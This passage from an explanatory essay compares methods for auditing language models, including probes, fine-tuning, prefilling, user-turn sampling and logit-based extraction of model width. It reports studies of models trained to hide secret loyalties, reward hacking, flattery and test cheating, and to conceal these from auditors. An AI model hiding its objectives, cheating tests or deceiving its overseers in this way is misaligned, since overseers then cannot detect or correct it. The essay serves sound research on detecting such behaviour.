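The model's original training has already set $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 1, so only the output weight $v$ still has to be learned. $x_2$ is zero in every example the auditor has. A linear probe keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ fixed and finds $v = 1$, which is correct for every input.

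Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes all the weights in very small steps. It stops when $v b_1 = 1$, since the training examples then have no error left. At that point $b_1$ has risen to about 1.27 and $v$ to only 0.79, while $b_2$ has stayed fixed because $x_2$ was zero in every training example. The model computes $x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$, which fits the auditor's examples exactly but is wrong when $x_2$ is nonzero.

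The damage happens because training adjusts the features while the output layer is still wrong. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest training the output layer first, as a linear probe, and then fine-tuning everything. On average this was 1% more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10% more accurate on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can still beat linear probing if the original features are poor or the new images closely resemble the old ones.

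It is unclear how much of this carries over to audits of language models. A language model that answers in words keeps the output layer from its original training, so the mechanism should matter less than when an auditor attaches a new classifier. Peng and colleagues attached new classifiers to their probed models and tested all the models on concepts not in the training data. Full fine-tuning still beat linear probing in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an auditor can't assume that the probe will generalise better.

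Probes have trouble with new data too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) found that the direction separating true from false medical answers was largely stable within medicine but not between some datasets. Differences in question format didn't explain the instability. The probe may have partly learned the structure of its dataset. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. A new probe design helped with length, but broad generalisation also required more varied training data.

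### Choosing between them

Once a model is in use, running a probe takes far less computation than running a separate classifier, because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the difference for Google's open Gemma models in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A linear probe on all layers of the 27B model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4B model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

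They also compared accuracy on about 7,000 attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with each detector set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a smaller fine-tuned classifier. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than either classifier did. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than the two fine-tuned classifiers' errors did.

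The fine-tuned classifiers in this comparison are separate models that read the conversation. The comparison shows that a probe can be a good detector that uses little compute, but not whether fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 itself would have revealed more. An auditor who studies a fixed set of texts also saves less compute, because they have to run the large model on every text to get its activations.

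Fine-tuning takes more computation than probing because each question needs its own altered copy of the model. Mehri and Schütze needed at least 770 fine-tuning runs for 70 relations and 11 models, some spread over as many as eight processors. Their probes only required running each model over the subjects and fitting small classifiers. An auditor with many questions can therefore start with probes and save fine-tuning for the most important questions, including some where the probe found nothing.

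| | Probe on a frozen model | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Dozens to thousands, with some kept for testing | Sometimes one example to bring out an ability; usually hundreds to test held-out facts |
| Cost | One run of the model over each text, then very little | Many training steps and a new copy of the model for each question |
| Access needed | Activations from at least one layer | The weights, or a developer who will run the training |
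| False conclusion from a success | "The model uses this information", when it may only be present | "The model already knew this", when training may have taught it |
| False conclusion from a failure | "The model doesn't know this", when the fact may be tied to other text or stored in a form the probe can't read | "The model doesn't know this", when the training may have been too short, in the wrong form or damaging |

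## What can an outsider learn through an API alone?

Most outsiders can't use probes or fine-tuning, but an API customer can question a model in several ways, some of which reveal more than an ordinary question does. As of late 2026, some leading closed models no longer allow the more revealing methods.

### From single replies to token probabilities

A single reply shows that a model can give an answer, but not how often it does. If an auditor sends the same question 1,000 times and 300 of the replies are wrong, the error rate is about 30%, give or take 3 percentage points. Repeated sampling can also turn up rare answers, especially at a high temperature.

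Some models no longer let customers choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove this setting unless they have switched reasoning off, and reasoning can't be switched off on GPT-6 Astra. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a request that sets the temperature can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. An auditor can still repeat a question to these models, but can't raise the temperature to make rare answers come up more often.

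Anthropic's API can refuse a request before the model writes anything, and the categories for these refusals include biology and "reasoning extraction". An outsider who gets such a refusal learns something about the safeguards, but not whether the model knows the answer.

An auditor can get around a model's refusal or denial by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) asked models how a secret loyalty would show in their replies, and began the answer with what looked like a private note ending in "My loyalty is to". In another version, they put the note in a hidden scratchpad, which a model might treat as private. The weakness of this method is that the model may invent a name to complete the sentence. Lamerton and Roger warn that models under this kind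 of pressure often make up hidden objectives that nobody trained into them.

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to its customers as a way to enforce a format or keep the model in character (*Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*). But Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog for software that connects programs to many models. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek and Mistral among the companies whose APIs accept it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can prefill its replies.

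An auditor can also have the model write the user's side of the conversation. A chat model predicts the next token of a text in which two speakers take turns, so if the text stops where the user's turn begins, the model writes what a user might say. Auditors hope this invented user will mention things that the model has learned to withhold as the assistant. In one of Lamerton and Roger's tests, the auditor named the politician whom a model secretly favoured and let the model write both sides. The invented user asked for concrete plans, and the model gave the harmful guidance that it normally withheld.

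In raw text completion, the auditor drops the conversation format and supplies the start of a document, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to", for the model to continue. Older APIs made both methods easy. Anthropic's Text Completions API accepted one long string containing the labels for both speakers, so a customer could end the string at the user's label. Anthropic has deprecated it in favour of an API that takes a list of separate messages. OpenAI stopped planning new public models for its Completions API, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002, babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. An outsider now usually needs an open-weight model to use either method.

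Token probabilities can replace a lot of sampling. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.001, an auditor would need about 1,000 requests to see it once, but a single request can reveal it if it is among the most likely tokens the API lists. OpenAI returns these probabilities only when reasoning is off, so customers can get them for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

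Google promoted token probabilities for Gemini, then withdrew them within about a year. Dong (2025) introduced them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* with the words "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." When a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why newer models no longer returned them, the reply on Google's forum was that this was intended for all 3.X models.

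### Automated auditors

Writing thousands of conversations by hand takes too long, so auditors increasingly have another language model do it. With Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, the auditor writes seed instructions that describe what to look for. An auditing model converses with the model under test and can adapt each message to the previous reply. A judge model then scores the transcript on scales such as "Concerning" and "Needs Attention", and people can read the highest-scoring transcripts.

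Unlike a fixed list of prompts, Petri can follow up on a strange reply, but it tends to search where its instructions direct it. Lamerton and Roger's vaguest instructions were to probe for hidden objectives of any kind, and their most specific were to play frustrated people who feel that the political system has failed one particular politician.

Judge models also make mistakes. Lamerton and Roger used one to read the replies to their fixed prompts, then checked every reply it flagged by hand. Only 71 of the 106 flagged replies showed the behaviour they were looking for. Checking by hand removed the false alarms but couldn't recover cases the judge missed.

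### How outputs can reveal a model's width

Outputs can also contain information about how a model is built. A model computes its logits, the scores for all possible next tokens, by multiplying the hidden vector $h$ from its last layer by a fixed matrix $W$. Every prompt produces a different $h$, but $W$ stays the same. Imagine a model with only four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers:

$$z = Wh, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

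| | Hidden vector | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third row is twice the first minus the second. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two rows, because two numbers determine each row. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be picked without any of them being a combination of the others. Here it is 2, which is also the length of the hidden vector, known as the model's width.

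*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works on real models. With the open model Pythia 1.4B, the rank rose with each new prompt and stopped at 2,048, the model's true width. Rounding errors keep the later rows from being exact combinations of the earlier ones, so the researchers looked for the point where the independent part of the data suddenly becomes tiny.

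Commercial APIs returned at most a few log-probabilities per request, so the researchers got the rest by using logit bias, an option that lets customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. Suppose "Paris" is the most likely token and "Lyon" is too unlikely to appear in the list. The auditor adds 20 to the logit for "Lyon", and it now appears with a log-probability 12 higher than that of "Paris". Subtracting the 20 shows that the original logit for "Lyon" was 8 lower than the one for "Paris". If each request lists five tokens, the auditor can measure four new ones each time and use the fifth as the reference. The auditor can find the model's width by measuring somewhat more tokens than the width itself.

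In this way, Carlini and colleagues spent about $1 and $2 to find that OpenAI's models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. For under $20 in total, they also recovered both models' final matrix $W$, except for an unknown linear transformation. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and OpenAI confirmed the number but asked them not to publish it.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their data suggested a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only inflate the figure. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, but a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could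 have many more.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to an attack by Carlini and colleagues. The attack was about ten times cheaper when customers could combine logit bias with log-probabilities, so one defence is to forbid combining them. Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits from the chosen tokens alone, by raising a token's bias until the model chose it over the others. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that worked without logit bias. The cheaper version of the attack doesn't work on models such as GPT-6 Astra, which don't return log-probabilities.

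### Is it the advertised model?

A company that resells access to a model could secretly replace it with a cheaper one. Asking the model for its name proves little, because the company can use a hidden instruction to make it give any name.

Complete logit vectors allow a much better test. In the four-token example, the Rome logit is always the sum of the Paris and Lyon logits, and the Oslo logit is always twice the Paris logit minus the Lyon logit. These rules come from $W$, so a model with a different $W$ would normally follow different rules. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on copies of a small Pythia model saved at different points in its training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's rules but not those of the copies saved just before and after it.

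They also describe what a customer could infer from a change over time:

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same rules | No update |
| Different logits, same rules | A new hidden prompt, or training that left $W$ unchanged |
| A change of low rank in the rules | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
| Entirely different rules | Full fine-tuning |

They did not test the LoRA row, which needs an efficient algorithm they left to future work. A match is strong evidence that two models share a final matrix, but a mismatch doesn't prove that they are unrelated. A company that passes off someone else's model as its own could fine-tune it slightly to avoid a match.

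Without token probabilities, an auditor has to compare samples of text. If the advertised model has open weights, the auditor can run a genuine copy and ask it the same questions as the model behind the API. Suppose the genuine copy picks "heads" 70% of the time when asked to toss a coin, and the model behind the API picks it 60% of the time. With 50 replies from each, this gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, it is nearly five times the standard error. But a hidden prompt or a different temperature could cause the gap, so the test shows that something differs, but not what. A dishonest company could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

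An auditor of a closed model has no genuine copy to run. They can compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's API, but they can't check the developer's claims this way.

### Did the model train on this document?

Copyright holders may want to know whether a model trained on their books, and evaluators may want to know whether it trained on the answers to their tests. The usual method is to measure the probability the model assigns to the text, because training on a document raises that probability. But a model can easily predict a contract full of stock phrases even if it never trained on it. The auditor therefore needs to compare the score with those of similar documents that the model can't have trained on, such as later work by the same author, and these may score differently because they discuss newer topics. If a large model trained on a document only once among trillions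 of tokens, the effect may also be too small to detect. A single document's score is thus weak evidence of whether the model trained on it.

APIs have also made the measurement harder. Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI's API once returned probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt, but now returns them only for the tokens the model generates. The customer can no longer score a whole document just by submitting it.

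An outsider can give a model the beginning of a passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. If a model that had never seen the passage had an independent 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would get 50 in a row right about once in a quadrillion attempts. A long match on unusual text is therefore good evidence that the model has seen the passage, possibly quoted in another document. The absence of a match is weak evidence that it hasn't, because models don't memorise everything they train on, and a developer may have trained the model not to recite.

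### How much a clean result rules out

An auditor who has run many trials without seeing a behaviour can calculate how common it could still be. If the behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

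A behaviour that never appears in 100 trials could still occur 3% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials in which the behaviour never appears, and at that rate it would occur about 1,000 times in 10 million conversations.

Running 30,000 trials need not be expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so if each output is 1,000 tokens, including any reasoning, the trials would cost $1,200 plus the price of the prompts. If the judge notices the behaviour only half the time, the auditor needs twice as many trials.

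The trials also have to be independent and relevant. Sending 100 prompts 300 times each gives 30,000 replies, but it covers only 100 situations. If the behaviour appears only when a user mentions a certain person, an auditor won't find it in 30,000 conversations that don't mention that person.

### The secret-loyalty audit

Lamerton and Roger trained a behaviour of this kind into three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models secretly favoured one politician. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in ways that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to do so. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

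The models showed the behaviour in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations in which the user had no extreme intentions, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance. These were direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, raw text completion and user-turn sampling. They ran each technique's ten prompts three times on each model. They repeated the audit with prompts that reflected different amounts of prior knowledge.

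When the prompts assumed only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, no technique detected the loyalty in any model. Adding the kind of user who sets it off made no difference. The first detections came when the prompts named the politician:

| Technique, with the politician known | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Prefilled reply | 0% | 0% | 0% |
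| Prefilled scratchpad | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw text completion | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| User-turn sampling | 10% | 0% | 7% |

Asking directly worked at least as well as the more elaborate techniques on the two smaller models, but the samples were small. The highest rate, 17%, was five replies out of 30, and zero out of 30 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The scoring was also strict, since the judge could count a reply as a detection only if it matched the politician, the circumstances and the behaviour. This kept invented confessions out of the results but excluded partial hints that a human auditor might have followed up.

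Petri did no better without inside information. Its judge scores reliably separated the trained models from the original Qwen models only when its instructions named both the politician and the circumstances, based on 20 conversations per model at each level of knowledge. With both named, human readers found the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model. That was still less often than in the researchers' own test conversations, so part of the problem was that the behaviour didn't reliably carry over to Petri's style of conversation.

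With these instructions, the original 1.5B model, which had no planted loyalty, gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, while the trained version did so in 40%. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a worrying transcript alone that someone planted a loyalty. An auditor can compare the model with the version from before the suspect training, but outsiders rarely have that version of a closed model.

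An auditor can repeat the audit with other politicians' names. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7B model and the static techniques, giving the prompts full information, they detected the behaviour in 18% of replies for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for four others. This control needs only an API, but the auditor's list must include the right name. Testing 100 politicians in 100 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations.

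Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100 from the training data, including samples from mostly harmless mixtures. Even in the most diluted mixture, one of the three conversations with the highest rating came from the planted data. But an API customer can't see training data, and the researchers point out that an attacker might be able to disguise it.

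The experiment did not include any white-box method, so it doesn't show that access to the activations or weights would have exposed this loyalty. The paper suggests that such a method might succeed, because simple probes have detected other models with planted triggers.

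## Which access finds more when the secret was planted on purpose?

Lamerton and Roger audited their secretly loyal models using only black-box methods. Other researchers have tried both kinds of access on the same planted secrets, and black-box methods found more in most of these comparisons. But the most successful black-box methods relied on prefilling, user-turn sampling and raw text completion, which many closed APIs no longer offer. White-box methods found more in a few cases, most clearly when the auditor could compare the model with a copy from before the secret was planted.

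### How the white-box tools work

The logit lens shows which word a model would produce if it stopped partway through its layers. The auditor takes the activation $h_\ell$ at a middle layer $\ell$, rescales it as the model does before its last step, and multiplies it by $W$, the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into logits:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

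Suppose a toy model has only three tokens, "gold", "silver" and "sorry", whose rows in $W$ are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). If we ignore the rescaling, a middle-layer vector of (3, 1) gives logits of 6, 3 and 2, so "gold" has a probability of about 0.94. If the later layers change the vector to (0, 4), the logits become 0, 0 and 8, and the model almost certainly says "sorry". An auditor who reads the middle layer can still see "gold", which the user never sees. A method similar to the logit lens lists the tokens whose input vectors are closest in direction to the activation, without using $W$.

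A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits an activation into simpler parts. Researchers train it to rebuild each activation from as few parts as possible:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f$$

Each $d_f$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and $a_f$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Another language model reads texts where a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "references to precious metals". Many features are active almost everywhere and are of little use to the auditor, so Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked features by their average strength multiplied by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is the share of ordinary tokens on which the feature is active. With invented numbers, a feature for gold with a strength of 3 that is active on 0.1% of tokens scores $3 \times \ln 1000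 \approx 20.7$, while a feature for the start of a sentence with a strength of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores $10 \times \ln 2 \approx 6.9$.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The auditor picks a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, and replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model writes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) computed an honesty vector by subtracting the activations after a dishonest reply from those after an honest one. They added it at every token, hoping the model would reveal what it normally hides. Higher strengths produced more evidence but less coherent text.

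With an activation oracle, the auditor can ask about activations in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. The auditor writes a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "What is the secret word?". At the $i$th placeholder, software adds an activation $v_i$ from the audited model to the oracle's own activation $h_i$:

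$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h_i$, so the auditor can use activations from any layer without adjusting their strength. The oracle was trained on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and guess the words just before or after those whose activations it was given. All of these activations came from the original model, so the oracle has to generalise to read a secret that someone fine-tuned in later.

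An auditor who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on $N$ = 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \left( h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x) \right)$$

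They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into words or used it for steering. One model had been fine-tuned to express a love of cats. The steered model produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

### A secret word, a coded instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński and colleagues planted three kinds of secret. In the first, Gemma 2 9B plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints. In the second, Llama 3.3 70B obeys an extra instruction written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters and digits. When the coded instruction was to deliver the message as a telegram, a training reply about the first smartphone had "STOP" between its sentences. In the third, one version of Gemma 2 9B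 treats every user as a woman and another treats every user as a man. When asked how much iron the user needs, the first version gives the amount for women. The researchers also trained all three kinds of model to keep the secret when asked about it.

The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It guessed the secret after seeing one exchange with the audited model and the output of one tool. For the coded instruction, it had five guesses, and GPT-4 scored the best one for similarity to the truth, so those figures are average scores, not shares of correct answers. The researchers used two sets of prompts, one with ordinary requests such as "Hint me." and one that demanded the secret directly.

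| What the auditor saw | Secret word, asked for a hint | Secret word, asked directly | Coded instruction, asked directly | User's gender, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 85.1 | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Feature descriptions from a sparse autoencoder | 62.4 | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
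| Prefilled reply | not tested | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User-turn sampling | not tested | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Two black-box methods almost solved the tasks of finding the coded instruction and the user's gender. To find the instruction, the auditor had the model continue a reply that began "My secret is:". To find the gender, the auditor had the model finish a user's message that began "Yes, it's:". White-box tools helped with both tasks but were much less effective.

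White-box tools doubled the auditor's success rate at finding the secret word when the prompts asked for a hint, but the researchers didn't try the black-box methods on those prompts. When the prompts demanded the word, user-turn sampling did slightly better than any white-box tool, although every method failed more than 90% of the time. The paper's abstract nonetheless says that white-box tools did best on the secret word.

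The logit lens fell from 84.0% to 4.1% largely because a model has to use its secret word to give a hint but can refuse a direct request to reveal it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that refusing doesn't require the model to activate the secret, so a tool often has nothing to read. An auditor should therefore read the activations while the model is doing a task that needs the secret, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret may not know which tasks those are. The problem doesn't affect every secret equally, since feature descriptions revealed the user's gender about as often from direct questions (87.0%) as from ordinary ones (85.4%).

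Prefilling failed on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed the word's English token. The auditor did notably better after asking for the word in another language. A developer who trains a model not to say certain words could unintentionally create the same obstacle.

As a check, the researchers also gave the auditor readings from the original Gemma, which had no secret word. The auditor's success at guessing the word from hints dropped from 42.1% to 19.4%, because it gave more weight to irrelevant words from the logit lens than to the hints. So a white-box tool can make an auditor less accurate when there is nothing for the tool to find.

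### Asking an oracle

Karvonen and colleagues later reported that their activation oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. That is also well above the 7.2% for user-turn sampling. On the coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% against 52% for the best earlier white-box tool, but user-turn sampling remained far ahead.

The models had learned to protect these secrets. For facts that a model will state freely, the oracle can be much worse than asking the model directly. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, then gave the oracle activations from the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The fine-tuned open models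 answered over 80% correctly when asked open-ended questions directly.

An oracle also tends to answer even when it has no evidence. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suggest asking it the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten samples agree. In their version of the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. With the filter, 94.3% of the answers kept were right, but only 19.4% of cases had an answer that passed.

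An oracle can have a badly placed threshold, like the small model that answered "YES" to every logic puzzle. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle scored 50% because it leaned towards "No" whatever the question. But the gap between its logits for "Yes" and "No" separated flattering from non-flattering cases with an AUC of 0.83.

It is also hard to tell where an oracle's correct answers come from. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor who can already read the text gains nothing. Sometimes an oracle does provide more than the text does. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning, and graded the explanations out of 5. An oracle with activations from the last 50 tokens scored 2.10, higher than the same model scored when it was given the full text and asked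 directly. With activations from only the final token, the oracle scored 1.26.

### When nobody says what to look for

The auditors of the three planted secrets knew what kind of secret to expect, but an auditor of a real model usually doesn't. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, human teams investigated a model trained to conceal a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it aimed for high training scores even when these didn't reflect good answers. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams detected the objective. This shows that a blind audit can succeed, but the number of successful teams is weak evidence of the value of internal access alone. Human auditors can combine chats, activations and training data where they have them, and training data can reveal an objective without any examination of the model's internals. Researchers also can't repeat the experiment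 with the same people once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language model and built many more targets. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, through example conversations or through 40,000 invented documents describing a model with the behaviour.

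Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One training method used only examples of good concealment. The other, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what not to write, and the models it produced concealed their behaviours better. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 models.

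The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In every run it could chat with the model and write the model's instructions, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each tool 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per tool across only 14 behaviours.

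| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9 |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3 |
| Chat and prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Chat and user-turn sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Chat and text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |

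Prefilling, user-turn sampling and text completion made no difference when the investigator had to write its own prompts. The gains came from having a helper model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, run them all and return the results.

Investigators with only chat access did fairly well because some behaviours were easy to see. For example, a model that flatters everyone will also flatter the investigator. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted was harder to find because it appeared only with certain users.

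Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that learned their behaviour from documents and concealment from good examples alone, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that learned their behaviour from conversations and had the same kind of concealment training, the tools made almost no difference. For models with KTO training, the tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the behaviour came from documents and 3.8 points when it came from conversations.

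The helper-written prompts also worked far better on some models than on others. With text completion, the investigator found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce similar text when it completes a document. On models with conversation training and KTO, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58.0% figure does not estimate how often such an audit would succeed on a real model with a hidden flaw, because nobody knows which of these groups such a model would most resemble.

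A customer of a closed API without prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion is closer to the chat-only investigator, which scored 35.5%. The customer could still have a helper model write many ordinary messages, though Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this as a separate tool. Petri does something similar, but they ran it with its standard instructions, which mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage rather than behaviours like flattery.

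Results for individual behaviours show how much success depends on matching the tool to the secret. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. An investigator limited to chat detected this in 1 of 16 runs. An investigator with a sparse autoencoder saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Investigators succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with helper-written prefills or text completions.

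Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped find this behaviour. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

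### Why good evidence didn't help

In practice, extra access reduced what the investigator found, because it used its tools badly. Access alone should never have this effect, since an auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box method. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why a tool can produce good evidence without helping the audit.

The investigator often barely used the tool. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it could have. When it had prefilling, it often began the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

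Some tools also misled the investigator. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time following up on the false confessions. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Investigators who read them questioned the model about a third as often as those who had only chat, and half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as a drive for self-preservation. Four of the models cared strongly about animal welfare and withheld information that could help users harm animals. The investigator detected this in 60 of 64 runs with only chat, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries. For the models that agree with users who are wrong, however, the summaries raised detections from 17 of 64 runs to 41.

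Even accurate evidence can fail to suggest the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator responded by asking about puzzles and coding in general and never checked for cheating. The feature's relevance is easy to see for someone who already knows about the cheating, but an auditor has to think of that possibility first. The same thing happened with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

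The results therefore depend on the tool, how it presents its output and the investigator's skill. *AuditBench* tested most of the white-box tools in a fairly passive form. The logit lens, sparse autoencoder and oracle returned readings from 50 fixed prompts, whereas the investigator could tell the helper model what kind of prompts to write. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same readings.

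Later work suggests that better design can change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the honesty-steering tool, which was the worst tool in the original comparison. On the document-trained models, the investigator found between 83% and 91% of the hidden behaviours with the rebuilt tool, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% without steering. The rebuilt tool did about as well as the helper-written text completions on the same groups, which makes it one of the best tools, and it needs no more access than the original. The paper attributes the gain to a different way of applying the vector and to new examples for computing it.

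Fine-tuning, which *AuditBench* did not offer its investigator, may also help. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a method that trains only a limited number of a model's parameters. The researchers first checked whether 13 of the AuditBench models showed their planted behaviour. A model passed if it showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3 14B. Seven passed, and the method worked on all seven, though this is a small test on models with strong behaviours. The check also suggests that an audit of one of the other six models could fail because the behaviour was hardly there.

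### Are planted secrets easier to read than real ones?

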